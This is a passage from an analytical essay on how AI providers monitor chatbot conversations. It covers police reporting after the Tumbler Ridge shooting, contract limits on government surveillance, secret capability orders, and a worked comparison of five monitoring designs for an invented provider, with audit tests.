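In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection identified the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar of British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to Hindustan Times' *Canada summons OpenAI executives on Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect's ChatGPT use*. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company to contact the police.

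OpenAI's rule at the time for alerting police required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company found no credible or imminent planning, so it told nobody, though it did ban the account. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then a teaching assistant and five children at a school in Tumbler Ridge, before killing herself. *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (The Independent, 2026) reported that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after learning of the attack.

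The case for telling the police earlier is strong. OpenAI's monitoring had already found the account and people had already read the messages, so a report would have required no new search. The ban protected OpenAI's service but not the town, and Van Rootselaar opened a second account. The police knew of earlier mental health incidents involving her, which OpenAI presumably did not, so they could have judged the messages with more context. Few people who plan violence tell a chatbot the date and the target, so a rule that waits for those details will miss many of them. People can die when a threat goes unreported, which is a greater harm than one user's loss of some privacy through a mistaken report.

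Canada's government summoned OpenAI's executives, and its justice minister threatened legislation. In a letter described in BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, OpenAI wrote that it would now refer such an account to the police. Its revised criteria, developed over the preceding months with specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, made more allowance for users who do not mention a target, means or time. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan.

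OpenAI still described the threshold as an imminent and credible risk, but its staff now apply those words differently. Outsiders know about this change because of a massacre and a letter to a minister. It didn't require a new classifier or a longer retention period.

Reporting a threatened shooting is hardly repurposing, since OpenAI justified its monitoring partly as a way to prevent harm. Nobody knows whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack, and looser criteria for reporting affect many harmless people. The operator in the earlier examples wrongly flags 10,000 conversations a day. If its reviewers passed on one in 1,000 of those, the police would receive ten mistaken reports a day, or 3,650 a year, about novelists, frightened teenagers and people making dark jokes. A visit from armed officers would be dangerous for some of them. Others might stop telling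 a chatbot about violent thoughts, including some who would have got help at its urging.

These arguments favour a narrow duty over no duty. A law could require a report when trained reviewers agree that a serious threat to life is probable, even if the threat has no specific date. It could also require the operator to publish how many reports it makes and how many turn out to be mistaken. It would need a fixed list of reportable harms, because a later minister may want reports about drug sales or illegal demonstrations.

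### A contract against mass surveillance

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense is a useful test of whether a contract can hold a powerful customer to agreed purposes, although it concerned what the customer could do with Claude rather than how Anthropic monitors its users. The department was using Claude on classified systems under a pilot contract that prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, the department wanted to replace these limits with "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, the department moved to exclude it from defence contracts, and Anthropic sued. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use".

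The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that further restrictions were unnecessary because law and policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans. One can also defend his position on democratic grounds, since voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but nobody elected Anthropic's management to decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

The difficulty is that, according to Just Security, the government does not count buying records from data brokers as "mass domestic surveillance". A language model can read those records and pick out everyone with a chosen trait, such as people likely to join a protest, much as a facet in Clio sorts conversations. Under a contract that allows any lawful use, each change in the law also changes what the government may do. In June 2026, for example, President Trump replaced his predecessor's rules on AI in national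 security with a memorandum that requires respect for privacy law but gives no details of how.

A specific ban gives more protection than a clause that only refers to the law, even if both sides expect to obey the law. OpenAI says its agreement with the Pentagon bans mass domestic surveillance. But a supplier probably can't see much of what happens on a classified network, so it may never learn of a breach. Its main sanction is to stop supplying, and the Pentagon had eight other companies to turn to.

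### Orders to build something new

Most government demands concern data that a company already has, but the United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act also allows ministers to issue a technical capability notice, which can require a company to be able to remove its own encryption. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups with keys held only on the user's devices.

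Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in the UK that month and said that existing British users would have to switch it off, because Apple could not do it for them. It also appealed to the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance, which in April refused to keep the existence of the case secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the British government had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users' data.

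Even after the notice, Apple could not decrypt backups for which it had no keys, but because of the notice, new British users could not get this protection at all. The law also forbids a company to reveal such a notice without permission, so the public learned of this one from a leak.

Secrecy is common in the United States too. Courts can forbid a provider from telling users about a warrant, and the FBI can attach a similar ban to national security letters, which request limited information about a user's identity. It is less clear whether US authorities can force a company to create a new capability. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court decided the question.

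Whether a technical safeguard survives an order depends on which kind of order it is:

| Safeguard | Order to hand over existing data | Order to build a new capability |
|---|---|---|
| No stored text | Survives, because there is nothing to hand over | Fails for future chats, which the provider can start to record |
| Keys held only by the customer | Survives at the provider, though the government can go to the customer | Fails if the provider copies prompts before encrypting them |
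| Key divided among five holders | Survives unless governments can compel three | Fails in the same way |
| Published statistics with strong differential privacy | Survives, because the statistics contain no list of names | Irrelevant, because the order would go to the chats behind them |
| Protected hardware with a public log | Survives while the hardware is secure | Fails for new data, but the new program has to appear in the log |

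Proton, a Swiss privacy company, has experienced both kinds. According to CyberInsider's *Proton says it rejected all 47 data requests targeting VPN users* (2026), Proton's VPN service, which hides users' network addresses, received 47 binding demands in the first half of 2026, each to identify who had been connected to a certain server at a certain time. Proton answered none of them because it had kept no connection logs. In 2021, however, Swiss authorities ordered its separate email service to start recording the network address of a French climate activist's account, and Proton complied.

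A public log makes a secret government order to change a provider's software harder to carry out. If phones reject any program missing from the log, the provider has to publish the new program, disguise it as a routine update or withdraw the service. The government can still forbid the provider to explain the entry, and outsiders would then have to work out what had happened from the code.

### Exceptions, appeals and redress

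Technical safeguards apply equally to malicious and justified searches. A differentially private result can't be used to identify a user, even one who is planning a murder, and a divided key works the same way for a stalking victim's request as for the stalker's. Only a procedure can ensure that somebody considers the facts, hears from the people affected and corrects mistakes.

If a provider bans our programmer because of the port scan, she needs a person who can read the conversation, admit the error and restore her account. Under the GDPR, she can request the data about her and seek compensation for unlawful processing. She can also demand that a human review any fully automated decision that seriously affects her. An American user facing prosecution can ask a court to exclude evidence from an unlawful search. Users can't do any of this if they never learn what happened, which is why EFF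 asks that they be notified before their data is disclosed.

A law can also restrict how later recipients use data after someone has decrypted it, when encryption no longer protects it. De Mello Barreto sketches a monitoring scheme limited to catastrophic harms such as biological weapons. Automated systems would look only for signs defined in advance, and the government could not receive unflagged conversations in bulk. The operator would delete collected data after a set period unless a warrant preserved it. The police could not use the data for other purposes, even if it revealed other crimes. An independent board would watch for any expansion of the scheme, and people could sue if their data was misused. A legislature could repeal any of these limits after another attack, but it would have to do so in public.

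Legal procedures can also be slow. More than eight months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, outside bodies were still trying to obtain OpenAI's records. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced in September 2026 that the province had sued OpenAI in California. She said the company had refused to give the province the shooter's chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner had separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, and the company was challenging that order in late October, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Still, a cryptographic proof could not explain why the company had not called the police even though a dozen employees had read the messages.

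To preserve evidence for appeals and inquiries, an operator could keep the text that led to each ban or police report until the appeal deadline passes. It could encrypt the text with a key split among several parties and let the affected user ask them to decrypt it. A court could also obtain the text, so the operator should keep only the conversations on which it acted.

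## Judging a whole design: one system and six requests to reuse it

Tarn is an invented AI provider whose chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day. It monitors them for one purpose, to catch people who want help with biological weapons. Its classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations, or 10,000 a day. Tarn could build this monitoring in five ways:

- A, logs: Tarn stores readable conversations with account names for 30 days. Reviewers need a colleague's approval to open one, and management decides who may search the whole log.
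- B, clusters: Tarn keeps the same log, but analysts see only Clio-style descriptions of groups. A few safety staff can trace a group to its accounts.
- C, sealed hardware: The chatbot runs inside attested hardware, and Tarn stores conversations for 30 days in encrypted form. Only programs listed in a public log can read them, and only differentially private totals come out.
- D, phone: A small chatbot and its classifier both run on the user's phone, which also saves old chats. Tarn receives encrypted reports that it can decrypt only as a total over many phones.
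- E, flags only: A classifier on Tarn's servers scores each conversation, and the servers then discard the text. For each flag, Tarn keeps the category, score, time and account number for 30 days.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing resembles E, since OpenAI receives alerts but not the text. For its classifier, Tarn could copy the design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), in which a probe that takes little compute screens the traffic first and a second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier.

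Two assumptions keep the comparison simple. The first is that Tarn, unusually, saves no chat history for its users outside the phone version. The second is that the chatbot in D does not run on Tarn's servers. If it did, Tarn could classify the prompts there, and D would protect users no better than E.

### Six requests

Somebody at Tarn wants to add a political category without announcing it. A colleague wants to search last month's chats for a phrase, and another wants the names of the users in a cluster about protests. The police bring a warrant for one account. A secret order requires Tarn to watch the members of a group from now on. A new owner buys Tarn and loosens its policy.

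The first table lists the action each request requires and who can take it alone. It lists Tarn for the warrant and the secret order because the authorities need the company's cooperation.

| Request | A: logs | B: clusters | C: sealed hardware | D: phone | E: flags only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a political category | New classifier; release staff | New question; analysts | New question; analysts | App update; whoever ships it | New classifier; release staff |
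| Search last month's chats | Query; management | Query on the log; management | Fails, except for noisy totals | App update; whoever ships it | Fails: no text |
| Name the people in a cluster | Search by topic; management | Trace; safety staff | Fails for stored chats | App update; whoever ships it | Look up flags; staff with access |
| Hand over one account | Export of chats; Tarn | Export of chats; Tarn | Fails for chats | Fails at Tarn | Export of flags; Tarn |
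| Watch a group from now on | Copies of their chats; Tarn | Copies of their chats; Tarn | New signed program; Tarn | App update; Tarn | Copies of their prompts; Tarn |
| Adopt a looser policy | New rules; the owner | New rules; the owner | New signed policy; the owner | App update; the owner | New rules; the owner |

The second table shows who outside Tarn could notice, and whether the reuse reaches data from before the request.

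| Request | A: logs | B: clusters | C: sealed hardware | D: phone | E: flags only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a political category | Nobody; yes | Nobody; yes | Nobody; totals only | Researchers; yes | Nobody; no |
| Search last month's chats | Nobody; yes | Nobody; yes | Nobody; totals only | Researchers; yes | Fails |
| Name the people in a cluster | Nobody; yes | Nobody; yes | Fails | Researchers; yes | Nobody; flags only |
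| Hand over one account | The court; yes | The court; yes | Fails | Fails | The court; flags only |
| Watch a group from now on | Nobody; yes | Nobody; yes | Readers of the log; no | Researchers, with luck; yes | Nobody; flags only |
| Adopt a looser policy | Users, if the terms change; yes | Users, if the terms change; yes | Readers of the log; no | Researchers; yes | Users, if the terms change; flags only |

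### Why B does no better than A

The clusters protect users from curious analysts, but management can still search the readable log directly. B even makes the political category easier to add, because an analyst only has to write a question, whereas A requires retraining a classifier.

The internal version of such a tool can also cover more people than the published research does. Anthropic's 2024 Clio paper left business customers out of its results, but the company ran Clio on a subset of its API traffic for safety investigations.

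### A gap in the sealed hardware

C resists most of the requests, but it would allow the political category without a new entry in the log, because its public policy leaves out the question the model answers, as Google's does in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. At an ε of 1 per conversation, Tarn could learn how many conversations supported a political party, usually to within three, but not whose they were.

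Tarn could close this gap by including a hash of the question in the policy and publishing the question's text. Developers would then need a new policy whenever they reworded a question, and couldn't apply the new wording to conversations already stored.

C is also the only version in which a new owner has to keep the old owner's promises about stored conversations, because each conversation stays tied to the policy under which it arrived. The new owner can sign a looser policy for later conversations, but only publicly. All of this assumes nobody at Tarn breaks into the hardware.

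### When less data is worse for the user

E cannot search old chats, but its table of flags already lists accounts by subject. After 30 days, the table holds about 300,000 mistaken entries. The assumed error rate is not especially pessimistic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. The same increase at Tarn would mean 38,000 extra refusals a day, though some may be correct and newer classifiers may do better.

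If the police bring a warrant for a wrongly flagged user, E gives them the label "biological weapons" but no conversation to check it against. Under A, they would get the conversation, which might show a student asking how vaccines work. E has the same problem when a provider contacts the police itself. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* reports that a Florida woman faced charges after Anthropic's system flagged her Claude conversations for human review and the company called the police. Under E, a reviewer would have no conversation to read before deciding whether to call them.

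Discarding text also deprives justified investigations of evidence. *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* (Levenson, 2026) describes a double murder case in Florida in which prosecutors cite a question the suspect allegedly asked ChatGPT about what happens to a person put in a bin bag and thrown in a dumpster. Tarn could supply such a question under A or B but not under C or E. Under D, the police would have to find it on the phone.

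Investigators can also start from a phrase and use a warrant to find the account that typed it. Infor.pl's *Masz AI w telefonie?*, which relays a report by Forbes, describes the first known US federal warrant to demand a ChatGPT user's data on the basis of prompts. The administrator of a network of child abuse sites told undercover agents he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant demanded the user's chat history, name, address and payment details, although the agents identified a suspect by other means. Under A or B, Tarn could answer such a warrant by searching all 300 million stored conversations. C could reveal roughly how many people had asked about Holmes and Q, and E could reveal nothing.

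### The secret order and the app update

An email provider has already faced something like the secret order. Fortune (2016) relayed a Reuters report that Yahoo, under an order from the secret US surveillance court, had installed software to search messages to hundreds of millions of accounts for a single piece of digital content. Stanford Law School summarises a later account that Yahoo complied with the help of a system for detecting child abuse images and spam, and was not allowed to disclose it. Yahoo said that scanning of this kind did not exist on its systems.

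People disagree about whether the existing filters were enough. Fortune pointed out that the image filters couldn't search text. That obstacle would not exist in A, B and E, where Tarn's classifiers already read every prompt. Tarn would have to log a new program in C and send out an update in D. Researchers might never see an update that went only to the group's phones.

D looks bad because one update satisfies every request except the warrant and can reach chats much older than a month. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) is more favourable to scanning on devices, arguing that the privacy risk is likely manageable in most cases and depends on the service around the scanner. Tarn's app supports this argument fairly well. If the phone's operating system confines the app to its own files, an update could search the user's chats with Tarn but not their photos or messages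 to friends.

### What each version gives up

Each version also makes it harder to stop someone who really wants a biological weapon:

- A can't connect requests made more than 30 days apart, unless Tarn keeps flagged text longer.
- B hides a lone attacker from analysts who see only clusters, so Tarn still needs the classifier and the log.
- C can block a dangerous answer but can't tell Tarn whom to ban.
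- D has the same limit, users can alter the app to skip the classifier, and the most capable models don't fit on a phone.
- E can't compare the wording of related requests, or check a flag before Tarn acts on it.

C could recover part of what it loses. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trains models for its Android keyboard in protected hardware, with a differential privacy guarantee that outsiders can verify. Tarn might use a similar method to improve its weapons classifier on real conversations without reading them, but it could also use that method to train a political classifier.

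### Combining designs

Suppose Tarn chooses E and adds a witnessed log of classifier changes. This is a tamper-evident record that independent organisations check and sign as it grows. Tarn could also run the chatbot and classifier in attested hardware that loads only logged programs.

| Request | E alone | E with a witnessed log | E with the log and attested hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a political category | Nobody outside sees it | Visible if Tarn logs it | Has to appear in the log |
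| Search last month's chats | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Name the people in a cluster | Flags name them | Flags name them | Flags name them |
| Hand over one account | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Watch a group from now on | Nobody outside sees it | Hidden if Tarn copies prompts without logging it | New program has to appear in the log |
| Adopt a looser policy | Users see new terms at most | Logged rules show the change | Logged rules and programs show the change |

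The log alone works only if Tarn is honest about what it runs, and the hardware removes most of the need to trust Tarn on this. But if Tarn retrained the weapons classifier to flag protests as well, outsiders would still see only a new fingerprint.

Neither addition protects people already in the table of flags. To protect them, Tarn would have to keep less data. Deleting flags after seven days would reduce the mistaken entries from 300,000 to 70,000. Encrypting the account numbers under a key divided among five holders would stop Tarn's staff from looking up names on their own. The same kind of key could encrypt the stored chats in A or B.

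For D, *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) describes a way to restrain whoever writes the list of forbidden content. The device blocks an item only if outside curators have signed it and a proof shows that it belongs to the published list. If any check fails, the device treats the item as harmless. Tarn's curators would have to sign a whole classifier, which is much harder to inspect than a list entry. Tarn also ships the app that checks the signatures, so an update could remove the check.

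Combinations can also make a design worse. If Tarn adds an ordinary chat history to E so that users can reread old conversations, Tarn again has readable text with account names attached. Searches and warrants then work as they do in A for as long as users keep their chats.

### A procedure for the assessor

The board of EU privacy regulators, EDPB (2024), has published a checklist for AI audits that takes in the whole system and its social setting as well as the model. For monitoring, the assessor should begin with these documents:

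1. A map of every copy of the data. Willing suggests asking about prompts, responses, logs, metadata, telemetry and safety signals, and about which countries' laws reach the servers. The map should also cover chat histories, backups, embeddings and summaries.
2. The full rules and categories, including superseded versions. Definitions change in this field. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered AI that can "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise.
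3. A list of who can change the classifier, the questions, the noise, the retention period and the app.
4. Counts of legal demands and of the provider's own reports to the police.
5. The terms that apply if someone buys the company.
6. A list of traffic that the monitoring skips. The headline of The Next Web's article shows how large such a gap can be.

Documents describe what should happen, so the assessor also needs to try some reuse. ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, includes ongoing testing in its audit controls, to ensure that organisations process only the minimum data they need. At Tarn, the tests might be:

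1. Ask staff to add a harmless secret category, such as sourdough baking, that applies only to test accounts. Record who had to agree, how long it took and whether anyone outside noticed.
2. Have test accounts use an invented phrase, and ask a manager to find it after one day and again after 31. In A, the first search should succeed and the second should fail. In E, both should fail, though a failed search is weak evidence because staff may have missed a copy.
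3. Give the lawyers a mock warrant for a test account, and look at what they would hand over.
4. Send approved test prompts through every route, including the API and contractors' tools, to see where the classifier isn't running.
5. In B, try to work out suppressed numbers by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations reported as 70% low and 29% medium frustration, which means the remaining one was high.
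6. In C, rebuild the programs from source, compare their hashes with the log, and ask to see the question currently in use.
7. In D, compare the updates that phones in different places receive.

If outside attackers also test the system, they should get generous help. Annamalai and colleagues argue that privacy audits are most informative when they assume an attacker stronger than the most practical one.

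Some answers should make the assessor suspicious:

- "We have never done that", when the question was whether the provider could.
- "Only authorised staff have access", with no word on who authorises them.
- "We don't keep your chats", from a provider that keeps flags, summaries or a chat history.
- "We use differential privacy", without the ε, the unit it protects and the period it covers.
- "Independent experts tested it", when the test excluded internal use.
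- "The log is tamper-proof", when nobody outside holds a copy of its latest hash. Anthropic uses this term for an access log that its reviewers can't suppress or modify, which leaves open whether management can.

If the tests go well, Tarn may fairly make the claims in the middle column, but not those on the right:

| Version | Fair claim | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A: logs | "Few employees can read your chats, and we delete them after 30 days." | "Nobody can read your chats." |
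| B: clusters | "Our analysts see groups, not conversations." | "Nobody can trace a group to you." |
| C: sealed hardware | "While the hardware is secure, we can't read stored chats or list who discussed a subject." | "We can use your data only to prevent biological attacks." |
| D: phone | "The current app keeps your chats on your phone." | "Your chats can never leave your phone." |
| E: flags only | "We can't search your old chats, because we don't keep them." | "We keep nothing about you." |

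The assessor should date the verdict and list the changes that would cancel it, such as a new owner, a new chip supplier or a chat history feature.
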